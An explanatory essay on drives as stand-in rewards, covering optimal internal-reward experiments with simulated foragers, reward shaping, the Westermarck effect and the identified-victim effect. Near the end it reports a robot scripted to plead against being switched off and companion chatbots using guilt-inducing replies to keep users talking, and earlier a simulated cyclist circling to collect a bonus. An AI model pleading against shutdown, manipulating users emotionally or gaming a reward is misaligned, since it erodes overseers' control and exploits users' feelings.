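Suppose a bird with those weights, 0.147 on food and 0.989 on recency, could suddenly see the worm from anywhere and plan perfectly. Sorg and colleagues did not run this case. The rough calculation that follows is original to this report, and it treats the recency bonus as depending only on the bird's square and its action.

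A bird that goes straight for each worm needs six steps, including the bite, if the new worm is in the next corridor, and seven if it is two corridors away. The next corridor is twice as likely on average, so the bird averages 6.33 steps per worm, or 0.158 worms per step. This is the highest possible rate, so food adds at most 0.147 × 0.158 = 0.023 per step to the internal reward.

Recency can add far more. Nine squares and five actions (four directions and eating) make 45 combinations. The bird can cycle through all 45, so that 45 steps pass before it repeats any of them. This cycle earns 0.989 × (1 − 1/45) = 0.967 per step from the bonus.

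The direct route also earns most of that. It uses only 19 of the 45 combinations, but each recurs after 19 steps on average, so the bonus is still about 0.93 per step.

| Plan | Worms per step | Reward from food | Reward from recency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to each worm | 0.158 | 0.023 | 0.929 | 0.952 |
| Tour of every action in every square | 0.044 | 0.007 | 0.967 | 0.974 |

Under these weights, the tour earns more reward than going straight for every worm. A bird on the tour passes the end of every corridor and eats the worms it meets there, about two per round, but it also spends time walking into walls and pecking at bare ground. A cleverer tour could pick up more worms, but a perfect planner would still roam, eating less often than it could, although it would not starve.

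The margin is narrow, about two hundredths of a point per step, and the birds in the experiment planned as if the bonuses would stay at their current values, so a real run might give a different result. But the weights were good only because the original bird had to search for its food. A bird that can see the worm wastes time by searching, and the reward still encourages it to search.

### Does it do harm to keep the old reward?

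It is easy to confuse the claim that capable agents no longer need the extra reward with the claim that they do worse if they keep it.

Sorg and colleagues presented the claim about need as a conjecture, and their first experiment supports it. Sorg states it outright in his dissertation, and it is close to true by definition, because if an agent already gets the highest possible score by pursuing the objective reward, no other reward can raise that score. The experiment can't show whether keeping the reward does harm, because the researchers chose new weights at every planning depth and never tested a bird that planned eight steps ahead with the weights that were best for a bird that planned three.

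Singh and colleagues cite the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argue on theoretical grounds that valuing food and sex for themselves can be harmful. A creature that fully understood how the world works would, they argue, leave more descendants if it wanted only descendants. The other wants help a creature that lacks this understanding. Samuelson and Swinkels similarly suggest that many people stay afraid of a snake after hearing that it is harmless because, as with doubtful mushrooms, a mistake may be fatal.

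An actual test would give a strong planner a reward tuned for a weak one. Sorg's dissertation does not seem to include this test, but two of its experiments come close.

The closest example is a simulated world with worms in one corner and fish in another. A worm is worth 0.04 and a fish 1, but to eat a fish the agent must first carry a worm to it without eating the worm. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg varied the length of the agent's life and searched for the best internal reward at each length. Agents that lived between 12,000 and 25,000 steps had time to learn to fish but not enough time left to benefit from it. For them, the best reward made worms highly attractive and fish highly aversive, although fish were worth more. From 26,000 steps, the best reward made fish attractive and worms aversive.

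Sorg then compared an agent whose reward was best for 25,000 steps with one whose reward was best for 26,000. The first soon settled on eating worms. The second started more slowly, but by step 26,000 it had overtaken the first and was scoring at a higher rate. A distaste for fish that suited a short life left the agent further and further behind in a longer one. This is good evidence that an outdated reward can do harm, although the comparison varied the agent's time rather than its ability to plan.

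The other experiment uses an old computer game, Hunt the Wumpus, in which the player has one arrow to kill a monster hidden in a dark cave full of pits. Sorg's agent could not work out how much information would be worth later, so he gave it a bonus for exploring places it was unsure about. The bonus raised its average score from 0.266 to 0.508. But sometimes the agent kept looking for pits after it had located the monster, when the information was useless and every extra step carried a small penalty.

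Other results suggest that this is not a general rule. Sorg and colleagues tested an agent that had to swing the tip of a simulated two-jointed arm above a line, and varied how finely the agent divided up the arm's positions and speeds. Almost the same internal reward, mostly a bonus for height, worked best at every resolution, so an agent that changed resolution could have kept its reward without doing worse.

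Some extra rewards might even stop having an effect once the agent predicts well. In another of the foraging worlds, the bird could not tell two dark squares apart, and with a food reward alone it kept walking in and out of the dark, expecting to come out on the far side. The best internal reward included a heavy penalty for being in places where the bird's predictions had recently failed. With this reward, the bird took the long way round, and its score rose from 0.0138 to 0.0895 worms per step. The same reward weights also worked in a different world, where a fan blew the bird away from the worm. They scored 0.0782 there, compared with 0.0806 for weights tuned to that world and 0.0335 for food alone.

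If someone repaired this bird's eyesight, its predictions in the dark would become accurate, the penalty there would shrink to almost nothing, and the bird could take the short way through. Better eyesight would not directly affect the recency bonus, which depends on how long ago the bird last did something. Whether an old reward does harm therefore depends partly on whether it responds to the limit itself or to something that merely accompanied the limit.

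An agent could also keep revising its reward. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012), in *Strong Mitigation*, split an agent's computing time between a part that plans and a part that adjusts the internal reward to increase the objective reward. They report that this worked better than spending all the time on planning in several simple worlds and in the board game Othello. In principle, such an agent could drop the recency bonus once it no longer helped. But the part that adjusts the internal reward has to receive the objective reward, and animals get no running count of their reproductive success that could correct a drive they had outgrown.

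### Added rewards that leave the best behaviour unchanged

Designers have long known that a badly chosen bonus can make an agent behave in ways they didn't intend. Sorg recounts a case from 1998 in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to reach a goal and gave it a small bonus for riding toward it. Because there was no matching penalty for riding away, the cyclist rode in circles and collected the bonus on every lap.

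Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell solved this problem in 1999 with *potential-based shaping*. The designer gives every state $s$ of the world a number $\phi(s)$, its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The agent then receives an added reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

For the cyclist, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Ignoring $\gamma$ for a moment, each metre towards the goal earns a point and each metre away loses one, so a full circle earns nothing. In general, the added rewards over $H$ steps sum to

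$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\phi(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^H\phi(s_H)-\phi(s_0)$$

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The agent can't do anything about $\phi(s_0)$, the potential of the state it starts in. If $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the other term shrinks towards zero as time goes on. The added reward therefore leaves the ranking of policies as it was, and whatever was best without it is still best with it. It can still speed up learning by showing the agent early on which way to go.

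This kind of reward would be safe to keep in a perfect planner. It could also have helped the bird in the first experiment, whose only weakness was its planning depth. Sorg shows that such a planner loses nothing by stopping early if it adds the true long-run value of the last state it considers. He also proves that a potential-based reward has the same effect. With the right potential, a bird that planned one step ahead would have foraged perfectly, and the reward would not have harmed a bird that planned eight steps ahead. But choosing that potential requires knowing the long-run value of every state, which amounts to having already solved the problem.

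The bird that could not see the worm never reaches the best behaviour, however long it learns, so it gains little from a guarantee that shaping will leave the best behaviour unchanged. It needs a reward that permanently changes how it acts. Singh and colleagues make this objection to shaping in general, and add that shaping's influence fades as the agent learns, whereas the drives psychologists study persist, as hunger does.

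Sorg compared the two kinds of reward directly, using planners that considered only a random sample of possible futures. In small mazes full of pits, rewards that could take any form beat potential-based ones. In Othello, the unrestricted rewards had no advantage when the program planned 2 moves ahead and a clear one at 16. At 32, the best reward of each kind did about equally well.

A designer may thus face a trade-off. The extra rewards that most help a permanently limited agent may be those that change which behavior is best, and such rewards can misdirect the agent if the limit goes away.

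### Rewards for agents that are still learning

Classic shaping attaches potentials to states of the world. Many of the bonuses designers use, such as rewards for novelty or surprise, depend instead on what the agent has already experienced, and they can fail badly. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict may get stuck in front of a television that flips channels at random, since the next picture is always a surprise. An agent rewarded for accurate predictions can end up facing a blank wall.

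Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend the theory to such cases. They treat the agent's whole history as part of its state, so that learning something counts as moving to a different state. (The abbreviation stands for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, the name for a decision problem set up in this way.) The potential can then depend on the history $h_t$ up to time $t$:

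$$F(h_t)=\gamma\,\phi(h_t)-\phi(h_{t-1})$$

The potential might, for example, be the number of different places the agent has visited, which rises only when the agent enters a new one.

In this framework the value of a state has two parts. The first is the value of being there, given what the agent believed at the start. The second is the extra reward the agent can earn by using the information it has gathered since. An hour in front of the flickering television may give the agent plenty of information, but none that helps it earn reward. A good potential tracks these two values rather than something that usually accompanies them.

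Lidayan and colleagues prove two results about added rewards of this form. When one system trains another to learn quickly across many tasks, the added reward leaves the best learning method unchanged, including how much it explores. An ordinary agent learning a single task can't end up with behaviour that maximises the combined reward at the expense of the real one, provided the potential never falls and has an upper limit. They also tested such rewards on a simple gambling problem and on Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and report that the rewards helped the agent explore.

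They want guarantees because more powerful learning algorithms may be better at finding behaviour that earns the added reward while sacrificing the real one. The perfect forager with the old weights would be an example. This is a warning rather than a measured result, but it fits the fish experiment and gives a reason to expect an old reward to do more harm in a strong optimiser than in a weak one.

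The second guarantee also has a drawback. The bonus for exploring must eventually run out, because a potential that never falls and has an upper limit can rise only so far. That suits an agent that explores for a while and then knows its world. But the bird with poor sight and no memory has to search again after every meal, all its life. Once the bonus ran out, it would stop searching and stay in an empty corridor.

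## Sibling recognition by shared childhood

People cannot perceive how closely they are related to someone, just as the simulated bird could not see a worm at the far end of a corridor. Relatedness still matters in natural selection, for two reasons. Someone who helps a brother or sister helps to spread copies of their own genes, and children of two siblings are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene. If people have a drive to help siblings and another to avoid sex with them, both drives have to respond to cues of relatedness.

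Other animals face the same problem. Many nesting birds feed whatever chick is in their nest, which is how cuckoos get other birds to raise their young. People can also be told who their relatives are, but Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, doubt that kin recognition evolved to rely on this. Suppose a boy has a full brother and a half-sister who has a different father. His relatedness to the brother is 0.5 and to the half-sister 0.25, but their mother is equally related to all three children and gains if he treats the other two alike. What she tells him may therefore not serve his genetic interests. If this is right, the drive to help siblings may have worked better if it didn't depend on what people said.

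### Westermarck's hypothesis

In 1891 the Finnish social scientist Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live very closely together from early childhood develop an innate aversion to sex with each other, now called the *Westermarck effect*. He attributed the aversion to living together rather than to kinship itself, because he thought an instinct could not tell kin from non-kin. Living together would have been a good enough cue, since children who grow up together are usually siblings. Sigmund Freud argued instead that incestuous desire comes first and the taboo suppresses it, and for much of the twentieth century most scholars sided against Westermarck.

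Studies of ordinary families can't settle whether growing up together causes sexual aversion, because siblings also share genes and are subject to the incest taboo. Researchers needed unrelated people who had grown up together, and they found them in Israel and Taiwan. If Westermarck was right, both are cases of mismatch, because a cue that normally identifies siblings caused aversion between people who weren't related.

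Kibbutzim are collective rural communities in Israel. Until about the 1980s, most raised children from birth in same-age groups that ate, bathed and slept in a communal house and saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. In 1971 the anthropologist Joseph Shepher published a study of 2,769 marriages among people who had grown up this way. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) reports that only 14 of the couples came from the same peer group, and that none of those 14 had been together throughout their first six years. (Shepher's original abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Incest Avoidance*, gives the number of marriages within a peer group as zero.) Shepher calculated that about 4% of marriages should have been within the group, which would be roughly 110.

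Marriage is a crude measure of attraction, though. Most of these young people went into the army after school and met many other possible partners there. Hartung reanalysed the data in 1985 and found that the number of marriages within peer groups was close to what chance would produce, given who else was available.

### Brides who grew up with their husbands

The evidence from Taiwan is stronger. Until the mid-twentieth century, many families there adopted a small girl, often a baby, and raised her to marry their son. Science News' *Mother and Child Disunion* describes a woman who gave away all five of her daughters and raised wives for her five sons, which saved her the dowries and the trouble of arranging ten marriages. In an ordinary arranged marriage, the couple usually first met on their wedding day.

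The anthropologist Arthur Wolf reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages from household registers kept by the Japanese colonial government. He reports in *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem* that women adopted early by their future husbands' families had 40% fewer children than women in ordinary marriages and were three times as likely to divorce. He also asked relatives and neighbours about 551 women. By their account, those who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had affairs.

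The effect also varied with the bride's age when she arrived. Divorce was a disgrace and therefore rare, so Wolf made a second index by subtracting five births for every divorce, his rough guess at how many children the couple would otherwise have had.

| Bride's age at adoption | Births per 1,000 years of marriage | Index adjusted for divorce |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 185 | 122 |
| 3 | 229 | 167 |
| 6 | 235 | 194 |
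| 9 | 266 | 248 |
| 12 | 274 | 251 |

Critics have offered social explanations, noting that families often treated these girls harshly and favoured the sons they were to marry, and that neighbours looked down on such marriages. But a bride who arrived at nine entered an equally despised marriage, and she had far more children than one who arrived as a baby. A critic could answer that the girl who arrived as a baby had suffered more years of bad treatment.

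Some of Wolf's other figures count against that answer. About 5% of the brides joined the family before their husbands were born, at ages from under one to five. If years of mistreatment were to blame, those who came at four or five should have had more children than those who came as babies. But fertility showed no clear trend with the bride's age at arrival, and it was low in the whole group, at 193 births per 1,000 years of marriage. The numbers are small, but they suggest that fertility depended on the younger partner's age when the two met.

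Wolf was puzzled about which partner felt the aversion. When the bride was the younger partner and arrived as a baby, the husband's age at the time made no difference unless he was at least eight, so the aversion seems to have been hers. Yet Wolf thought that wives in these families had too little power to keep an eager husband away, so the husbands must have felt it too.

### Two cues and one estimate

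Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, suggested that people use two cues to recognise siblings. The better cue is seeing your own mother care for a newborn. Only the older sibling can have it, because the younger sibling was not yet born when the older was a baby. The younger sibling has to rely on the second cue, the number of years the two have lived together.

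The researchers could not assign children to families, so they surveyed more than 600 people, mostly American students, who had grown up in different kinds of families. Participants reported how many favours they had done for each sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to them. They also rated how disgusting they would find sexual contact with the sibling, and ranked 19 offences by how wrong they were, including consensual sex between a brother and sister the participants did not know.

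The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with years of living together. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Had not seen mother with the newborn | Had seen mother with the newborn |
|---|---|---|
| Help for the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Disgust, ranked against other acts | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, rated on a scale (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |

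People who had seen their mother with the baby were helpful and averse to incest however long they had lived with the sibling. Without that cue, it took between 14 and 18 years of living together to reach the same level. The stronger cue cancelled the weaker one's effect on both helping and aversion, whereas the effects should have added up if the cues had acted separately on each feeling. Lieberman and her co-authors conclude that the brain combines the cues into a single estimate of relatedness, which then affects both feelings.

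This is only a correlation, and stable, close-knit families might produce both long shared childhoods and conventional morals. The researchers checked for this and found that moral opposition to incest rose with years spent living with a sibling of the opposite sex, but not with one of the same sex. Years together also did not predict how generous people considered themselves in general. It is hard to see how growing up in a stable, close-knit family would produce that pattern.

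The two cues may also explain Wolf's puzzle. A boy who watched his mother nurse his future bride would have had the stronger cue whatever his age, while the bride's only cue was the years she had lived in the house. Sznycer and colleagues say that the interaction between the cues accounts for the Taiwanese fertility figures. However, couples had more children when the husband was eight or nine years older, which fits this explanation badly because he too would have seen his mother with the baby.

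### When belief and cue disagree

Most people who grow up with a stepbrother know that he is not a blood relative. Lieberman and colleagues used such cases to test whether people respond to that knowledge or to having lived together. People who had lived longer with an older step- or adoptive sibling were more willing to help that sibling (a correlation of 0.38, from 22 pairs), and men who had lived longer with an older step- or adoptive sister felt more disgust at the idea of sex with her (0.47, from 16 pairs). The researchers write that living together "trumps" belief about relatedness.

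That goes a little too far, because the samples are tiny and everyone in them held the same belief. The test can show that the cue still works on people who know better, but not how much knowing better weakens the feeling.

A larger comparison covered people with older siblings of every kind. Years together still predicted all three measures of aversion after the researchers controlled for what people believed about their relatedness, but belief predicted none of the three after they controlled for years together. *Does morality have a biological basis?* (Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides, 2003), an earlier survey, likewise found that belief made no difference to moral opposition to incest once the time spent living together was taken into account. In the larger comparison, belief had a clear effect of its own on helping (0.29), while the remaining effect of years together (0.12) was too weak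 to be sure of.

So knowing who is family seems to affect altruism but not disgust. The difference may come partly from how the two were measured. Someone deciding whether to donate a kidney might consider duty as well as affection, and duty depends on who they think is family, while disgust leaves less room for deliberation.

### Interviews from the kibbutz

Unlike Shepher, Shor and Simchai asked people how they had felt. They interviewed 60 people from 22 kibbutzim, all of whom had lived with their peer group from birth to at least age six. Of these, 53% had been attracted to at least one of their peers, 43% described themselves as indifferent, and only two people reported aversion. Yet only three had ever had consensual intercourse with a peer. Half said they had not wanted to damage the group, and many remembered adults disapproving of such relationships. On this account, the shortage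 of marriages has a social explanation that does not require aversion.

The interviews are good evidence against a strong, universal aversion, but they are less convincing against a weaker effect. An interviewee counted as attracted if they had wanted even one of the roughly six people of the opposite sex in their group, and the interviews did not compare this with how they felt about outsiders. One man of 24 did make the comparison and said he had been somewhat less attracted to the girls in his group than to other girls.

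Three other sociologists, Maryanski, Sanderson and Russell, objected that by the 1970s many kibbutz children were spending much more time with their parents, so the younger interviewees had not had the classic upbringing. In their reply, *Exposing the Myth of Sexual Aversion in the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2012), Shor and Simchai point out that they had excluded anyone who slept at home before age six. They also accept that growing up together probably has some effect on attraction, perhaps because people get used to each other. In *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* (2015), Shor grants that the Taiwanese marriages are evidence of reduced attraction even where families encouraged the match. The disagreement is now mostly about whether "aversion" is the right word and how much of the feeling towards real siblings comes from the taboo.

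Shor has a strong point on the second of these. He discusses a survey of 49 kibbutz-raised adults by Lieberman and a colleague. The longer the men had lived with a female peer, the less she attracted them, as Westermarck would predict, but the women showed the opposite pattern. On a scale from 1 (most wrong) to 10 (least wrong), participants rated sex between siblings 3.76 on average and sex between kibbutz classmates 8.86, yet they had spent more of their childhood with classmates than with siblings. Defenders of the two-cue theory can reply that no participant had seen their own mother nursing a classmate, but Shor notes that they had seldom seen her nursing a sibling either. They must have learned who their siblings were in some other way, and the obvious explanation is that it was common knowledge.

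### Newer tests

The findings about helping have held up well. Sznycer and colleagues repeated the study with about 800 people in six samples from California, Hawaii, Belgium, Argentina and a village in Dominica. One of the two Californian samples may overlap with the original one, because the participants' ages have the same range, average and spread. Years together again predicted help mainly for those who had not seen their mother with the newborn. Seeing one's father with the baby made no difference, perhaps because fatherhood is less certain than motherhood. *Kin detection cues and sibling relationship quality in adulthood*, based on a large sample of Finns, links both cues to more contact, closeness and help between adult siblings.

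The evidence on aversion is more mixed. Sznycer and colleagues describe a Belgian experiment that measured young women's facial muscle activity as they imagined sexual acts with their brothers. Those who had lived longer with an older brother showed more disgust. However, *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found the expected effect for years spent with a same-sex sibling but not with an opposite-sex sibling, the reverse of what Lieberman had reported.

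Babchishin, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest*, surveyed 1,863 adults, mainly in North America and Germany, and 13% reported some sexual contact with a sibling, typically beginning at around the age of ten. People who had lived in close proximity to the sibling were slightly less likely to report it, but this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Those factors included disgust and sexual interest in the sibling, through which a shared childhood is supposed to have its effect, so the result counts less against the theory than it seems to. Seeing one's mother with the newborn sibling had no link with sexual contact even before the controls, which is harder for the theory to explain. However, about half the cases were coercive, and a person's own aversion does little to prevent contact that someone else forces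 on them.

### What knowledge changes

The Taiwanese couples knew by their wedding that they were not brother and sister. One critic of Wolf argues that the marriage felt like incest because many of them had grown up believing they were siblings and learned otherwise only shortly before the wedding. Even if so, learning the truth did not undo the feeling, so a DNA test confirming it would not have helped.

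Sexual aversion between people who grew up together seems to resemble the simulated bird's recency bonus, which better eyesight would not have removed. The aversion depends on how they spent their childhood, which nothing they learn later can change. The same may not be true of every drive, since the results for helping suggest that what people believe affects whom they help.

People can act against a drive even when their knowledge doesn't change it. Shor and Simchai note that the Taiwanese couples had more than four children on average, so most of them overcame whatever reluctance they felt, or their families made them. In the kibbutzim, people who were attracted to each other mostly did not act on it. Behaviour is therefore a poor guide to feeling in both places, which is one reason the argument has lasted so long.

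Someone who understood the Westermarck effect could also plan around it. A Taiwanese family could have waited until the girl was nine before bringing her home, which would have spared the couple much of the aversion by changing the cue. Explaining genetics to them on their wedding day would have come too late. But the family would have needed a motive beyond understanding the effect, in this case the wish for many grandchildren.

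## Compassion for a single visible victim

Compassion is a social drive that makes other people's suffering distressing and its relief rewarding. People can't perceive another person's suffering directly, just as they can't perceive relatedness, so compassion also has to respond to cues. A cry, a frightened face, or a name with a short story attached can trigger it.

For most of human history these cues probably served people well. In a small group, a child people could hear crying was usually one they knew, often a relative, and close enough to feed or carry home. People had no news of famines a thousand miles away and could have done nothing about them. This part of the explanation is inference, as it is for the taste for sugar, but researchers can test whether compassion still follows these cues now that people do hear about distant famines.

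People often seem to give more to one particular victim than to anonymous or statistical ones, a tendency psychologists call the *identified-victim effect*. The idea goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Thomas Schelling. In 1987 the American public sent more than $700,000 to a child known as Baby Jessica, who had fallen into a well in Texas. In another case, people gave over $48,000 to rescue a dog from a ship adrift in the Pacific.

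### Rokia and the millions

The best-known experiments are by Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter inviting them to give some of the money to Save the Children. One version of the letter had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced hunger. Another gave figures, such as three million hungry children in Malawi. Half the participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics, with Baby Jessica as an example.

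| Letter | Average gift without the lesson | Average gift after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people consistent, but only by halving what they gave to Rokia. Perhaps, when told that others give more to identified victims, they took "more" to mean "too much". In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told some people that others give less to statistical victims, but the change in wording made no detectable difference.

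Giving people more information did not raise donations either. In a third experiment, with 159 people, donations averaged $2.38 after a letter about Rokia alone, $1.14 after one with only the statistics, and $1.43 after one with both. In a fourth, people who had just done arithmetic gave Rokia about half as much as people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby". Donations in response to the statistics hardly differed between the two groups.

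Small and her co-authors conclude that deliberate thought weakens sympathy for one victim without creating any for the many, but their data support this only in part. After the first experiment, participants rated how upset, touched and sympathetic they felt, and the ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. These feelings correlated most strongly with donations among people who saw Rokia without the lesson (0.55, against 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). So the lesson may have changed how much people acted on their sympathy rather than how much they felt.

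The effect may occur even when donors don't know who the victim is. In *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, Small and Loewenstein (2003) let people who had kept their money in an experiment share it with others who had lost theirs. Participants knew the losers only by number, and gave more when the recipient's number had already been drawn than when it was about to be drawn. Donors to a housing charity likewise gave more when its letter said the family had already been selected, although no letter identified the family. However, in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, Kogut and Ritov (2005) found that names and pictures raised giving for one sick child but not for a group of eight.

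### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

People also respond weakly to the number of victims. The standard example comes from the legal dispute over the Exxon Valdez, a tanker that spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to estimate the damage by *contingent valuation*, a method that asks people how much they would pay to protect something, so it hired a research team to examine whether the method works.

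*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) describes a survey of 1,205 shoppers at two malls in Georgia. The shoppers read that migratory birds were dying in ponds of waste oil and that wire nets could prevent this. Each then stated the most their household would agree to pay for the nets per year through higher prices. The questionnaires differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

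| Birds saved per year | Share of all birds on the flyway, as described | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | $88 | $25 |

Answers varied so much that each mean could easily be off by $10 or $20, so the survey might have missed a modest rise. It could not have missed a rise close to proportional to the number of birds, since $80 for 2,000 birds would imply $8,000 for 200,000. People may reasonably value the last bird less than the first, but it is hard to think of a reason to value the extra 198,000 at about eight dollars. Daniel Kahneman later suggested that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and decide how much to pay by how that picture makes them feel, regardless of how many birds there are.

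The result may also have more mundane explanations. The percentages made the three numbers sound alike. In early discussion groups about the team's surveys, many people guessed what the measures would cost rather than what they were worth, and nets over the same ponds cost the same however many birds they save. The researchers reworded the question to prevent this, but they can't be sure it worked. They also excluded 29% of the answers as protests, outliers or otherwise unusable. Exxon had an obvious interest in the outcome, although a member of the team has since written that the company put no pressure on them.

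### What the replications left standing

In a 2016 meta-analysis of 41 effect sizes, Lee and Feeley found that the identified-victim effect was very small on average. The correlation between identifying a victim and receiving help was 0.05, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation. The effect appeared mainly when the appeal asked for money and showed a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for their situation. Rokia's letter fits this description fairly well. The largest studies found almost no effect, and one with 12,802 participants found a correlation of 0.004.

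Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the same studies. They found signs that researchers had published positive results more readily than negative ones, and the average effect fell to 0.002 once they corrected for this. They also ran a large preregistered replication of the Rokia study, with methods and analysis fixed in advance. Identifying the victim explained about 6% of the variation in gifts in the original experiment but none in the replication, where the upper limit was 0.3%. FORRT's page on *Sympathy and callousness*, part of an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication attempt and as a failure.

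This also undermines the more famous conclusion that insight breeds callousness. If people give Rokia nothing extra to begin with, a lesson has nothing to take away. (The effect survives comfortably in reviews of the literature. Zhou (2026), in *Psychological Mechanisms and Impacts of the Identifiable Victim Effect*, still treats it as an established emotional heuristic.)

Another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's studies with 1,835 Americans and found no advantage for a named and pictured child, whether alone or in a group. Participants were deciding how much of an imaginary five dollars to give, and many offered all of it, which left little room for differences. OConnor, Lee and colleagues (2022) point out that hypothetical choices often fail to predict moral behaviour, including donations. That is a reasonable caution about this replication, but the original effect still needs positive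 evidence.

Insensitivity to the number of victims has held up better. In the same replication, people gave no more to save eight dying children than to save one, although the sum needed was the same, so each dollar would have done eight times as much good. A stronger claim, called *compassion fade*, is that larger groups receive less help than single victims. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, supports this claim on average, but the effect does not seem to be universal. Kogut, Slovic and Vastfjall (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, found a preference for single victims among western Israelis but not among Bedouin, whose culture is more collectivist. For environmental causes, *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* reports the effect only among non-environmentalists.

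How much people give also depends on who is suffering. The Americans in the replication offered less to children with Russian names than to children with American ones. Chan and Feldman's *Factors impacting effective altruism* likewise confirmed an earlier finding that people prefer to give to their own group. The difference was about half a standard deviation, far larger than the effect of a photograph in any of the replications.

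The evidence that seeing a victim's face makes people more generous is weak, and cases like Baby Jessica's can mislead because people forget the appeals for identified children that raised very little. There is better evidence that compassion depends on whether someone is in need and whether they belong to one's own group, but hardly on how many people are in need. That would fit a drive that developed where people usually encountered one person in need at a time.

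### Cues stronger than the real thing

An exaggerated version of a cue may trigger a drive more strongly than the real thing does. Biologists call such an exaggerated cue a *supernormal stimulus*. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied the effect in gulls, which have a red spot on the lower bill. A hungry chick pecks at the spot, and the parent brings up food. *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication* notes that chicks that peck more generally receive more food, so the cue works well in nature. But Tinbergen and a colleague found in 1950 that chicks peck even faster at a thin red rod with three white stripes near the tip, which looks very little like a parent. Similarly, adult gulls preferred to sit on a gigantic cubical "egg" of the wrong colour rather than on their own eggs, according to *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*.

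Textbooks simplify this story. Machteld (2013), a researcher who blogged about a later repetition of the experiments, notes that Tinbergen's original data did not show the famous preference for a red patch. The chicks pecked more at a black one, which Tinbergen attributed to a flaw in the procedure and corrected for. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, examined a separate finding, the appeal of the striped rod, in a related species. She found some evidence that the rod appeals because it resembles food that chicks like, and that chicks quickly adjust their pecking with experience.

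Exaggerated cues don't always work, either. Earlier work had described the begging call of cuckoo chicks as supernormal, so it should make foster parents bring more food. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* reports that when researchers played the call to barn swallows, the parents did not feed their young more often, and the males fed them less.

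The features of infants are the most likely triggers of human compassion. In 1943 the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, a high forehead, big low-set eyes, round cheeks and short limbs trigger care in adults. Melanie Glocker and colleagues later altered photographs of babies to strengthen or weaken these features, and students said they felt more inclined to look after the babies with the stronger ones. Many puppies, dolls and cartoon animals have the same features, which may be part of why a stranded dog can raise $48,000.

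Robots and chatbots can give cues of need when they have no needs. In 2018 Aike Horstmann and colleagues in Germany asked volunteers to switch off a small humanoid robot after a session with it. They had programmed the robot to plead with 43 of the volunteers to leave it on, and 13 did. Some said they felt sorry for it. All of them knew it was a machine, but the cue still affected them, just as years of living together affected stepsiblings who knew they were not related by blood.

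Evidence on companion chatbots, which people use as friends or partners, is newer and harder to interpret. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes on six companion apps and found that the chatbots answered about two in five with a guilt-inducing remark or another emotional tactic to keep the user talking. In experiments, such replies increased people's activity after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. The researchers traced this mainly to curiosity and anger, so it is poor evidence of compassion, though better evidence that software can now produce emotional appeals cheaply and when they work best.

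### Reasoning past the cue

A mind with more knowledge and better reasoning could care about people whose suffering it never sees. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in *The Expanding Circle* (1981) that this has already happened to some extent. In his account, altruism began as an evolved drive to help relatives and members of one's group. But people who live together have to justify their conduct to one another with reasons that others can accept, and "it benefits me" is not enough. They therefore have to treat their own interests as no more important than their neighbours'. Singer argued that someone who accepts this has no good reason to limit their concern to their village, their nation or even their species.

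In the early 1790s, for example, many people in Britain boycotted slave-grown sugar. The campaigner Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people took part, and very few of them can have seen a plantation. They gave up a food they had a drive to eat in order to help people they would never meet. Reasoning may not fully explain the boycott, since the campaign's emblem was a single kneeling man in chains.

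One objection is that people can also become consistent by caring less, as did those who read the lesson before learning about Rokia. Singer's argument also requires accepting that suffering matters no matter who suffers, and the lesson gave them no reason to accept that. A later preregistered experiment gave participants a reason, using a version of Singer's argument that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child from drowning in a pond should also help distant children. Reading the argument raised donations about as much as seeing a picture of a single child.

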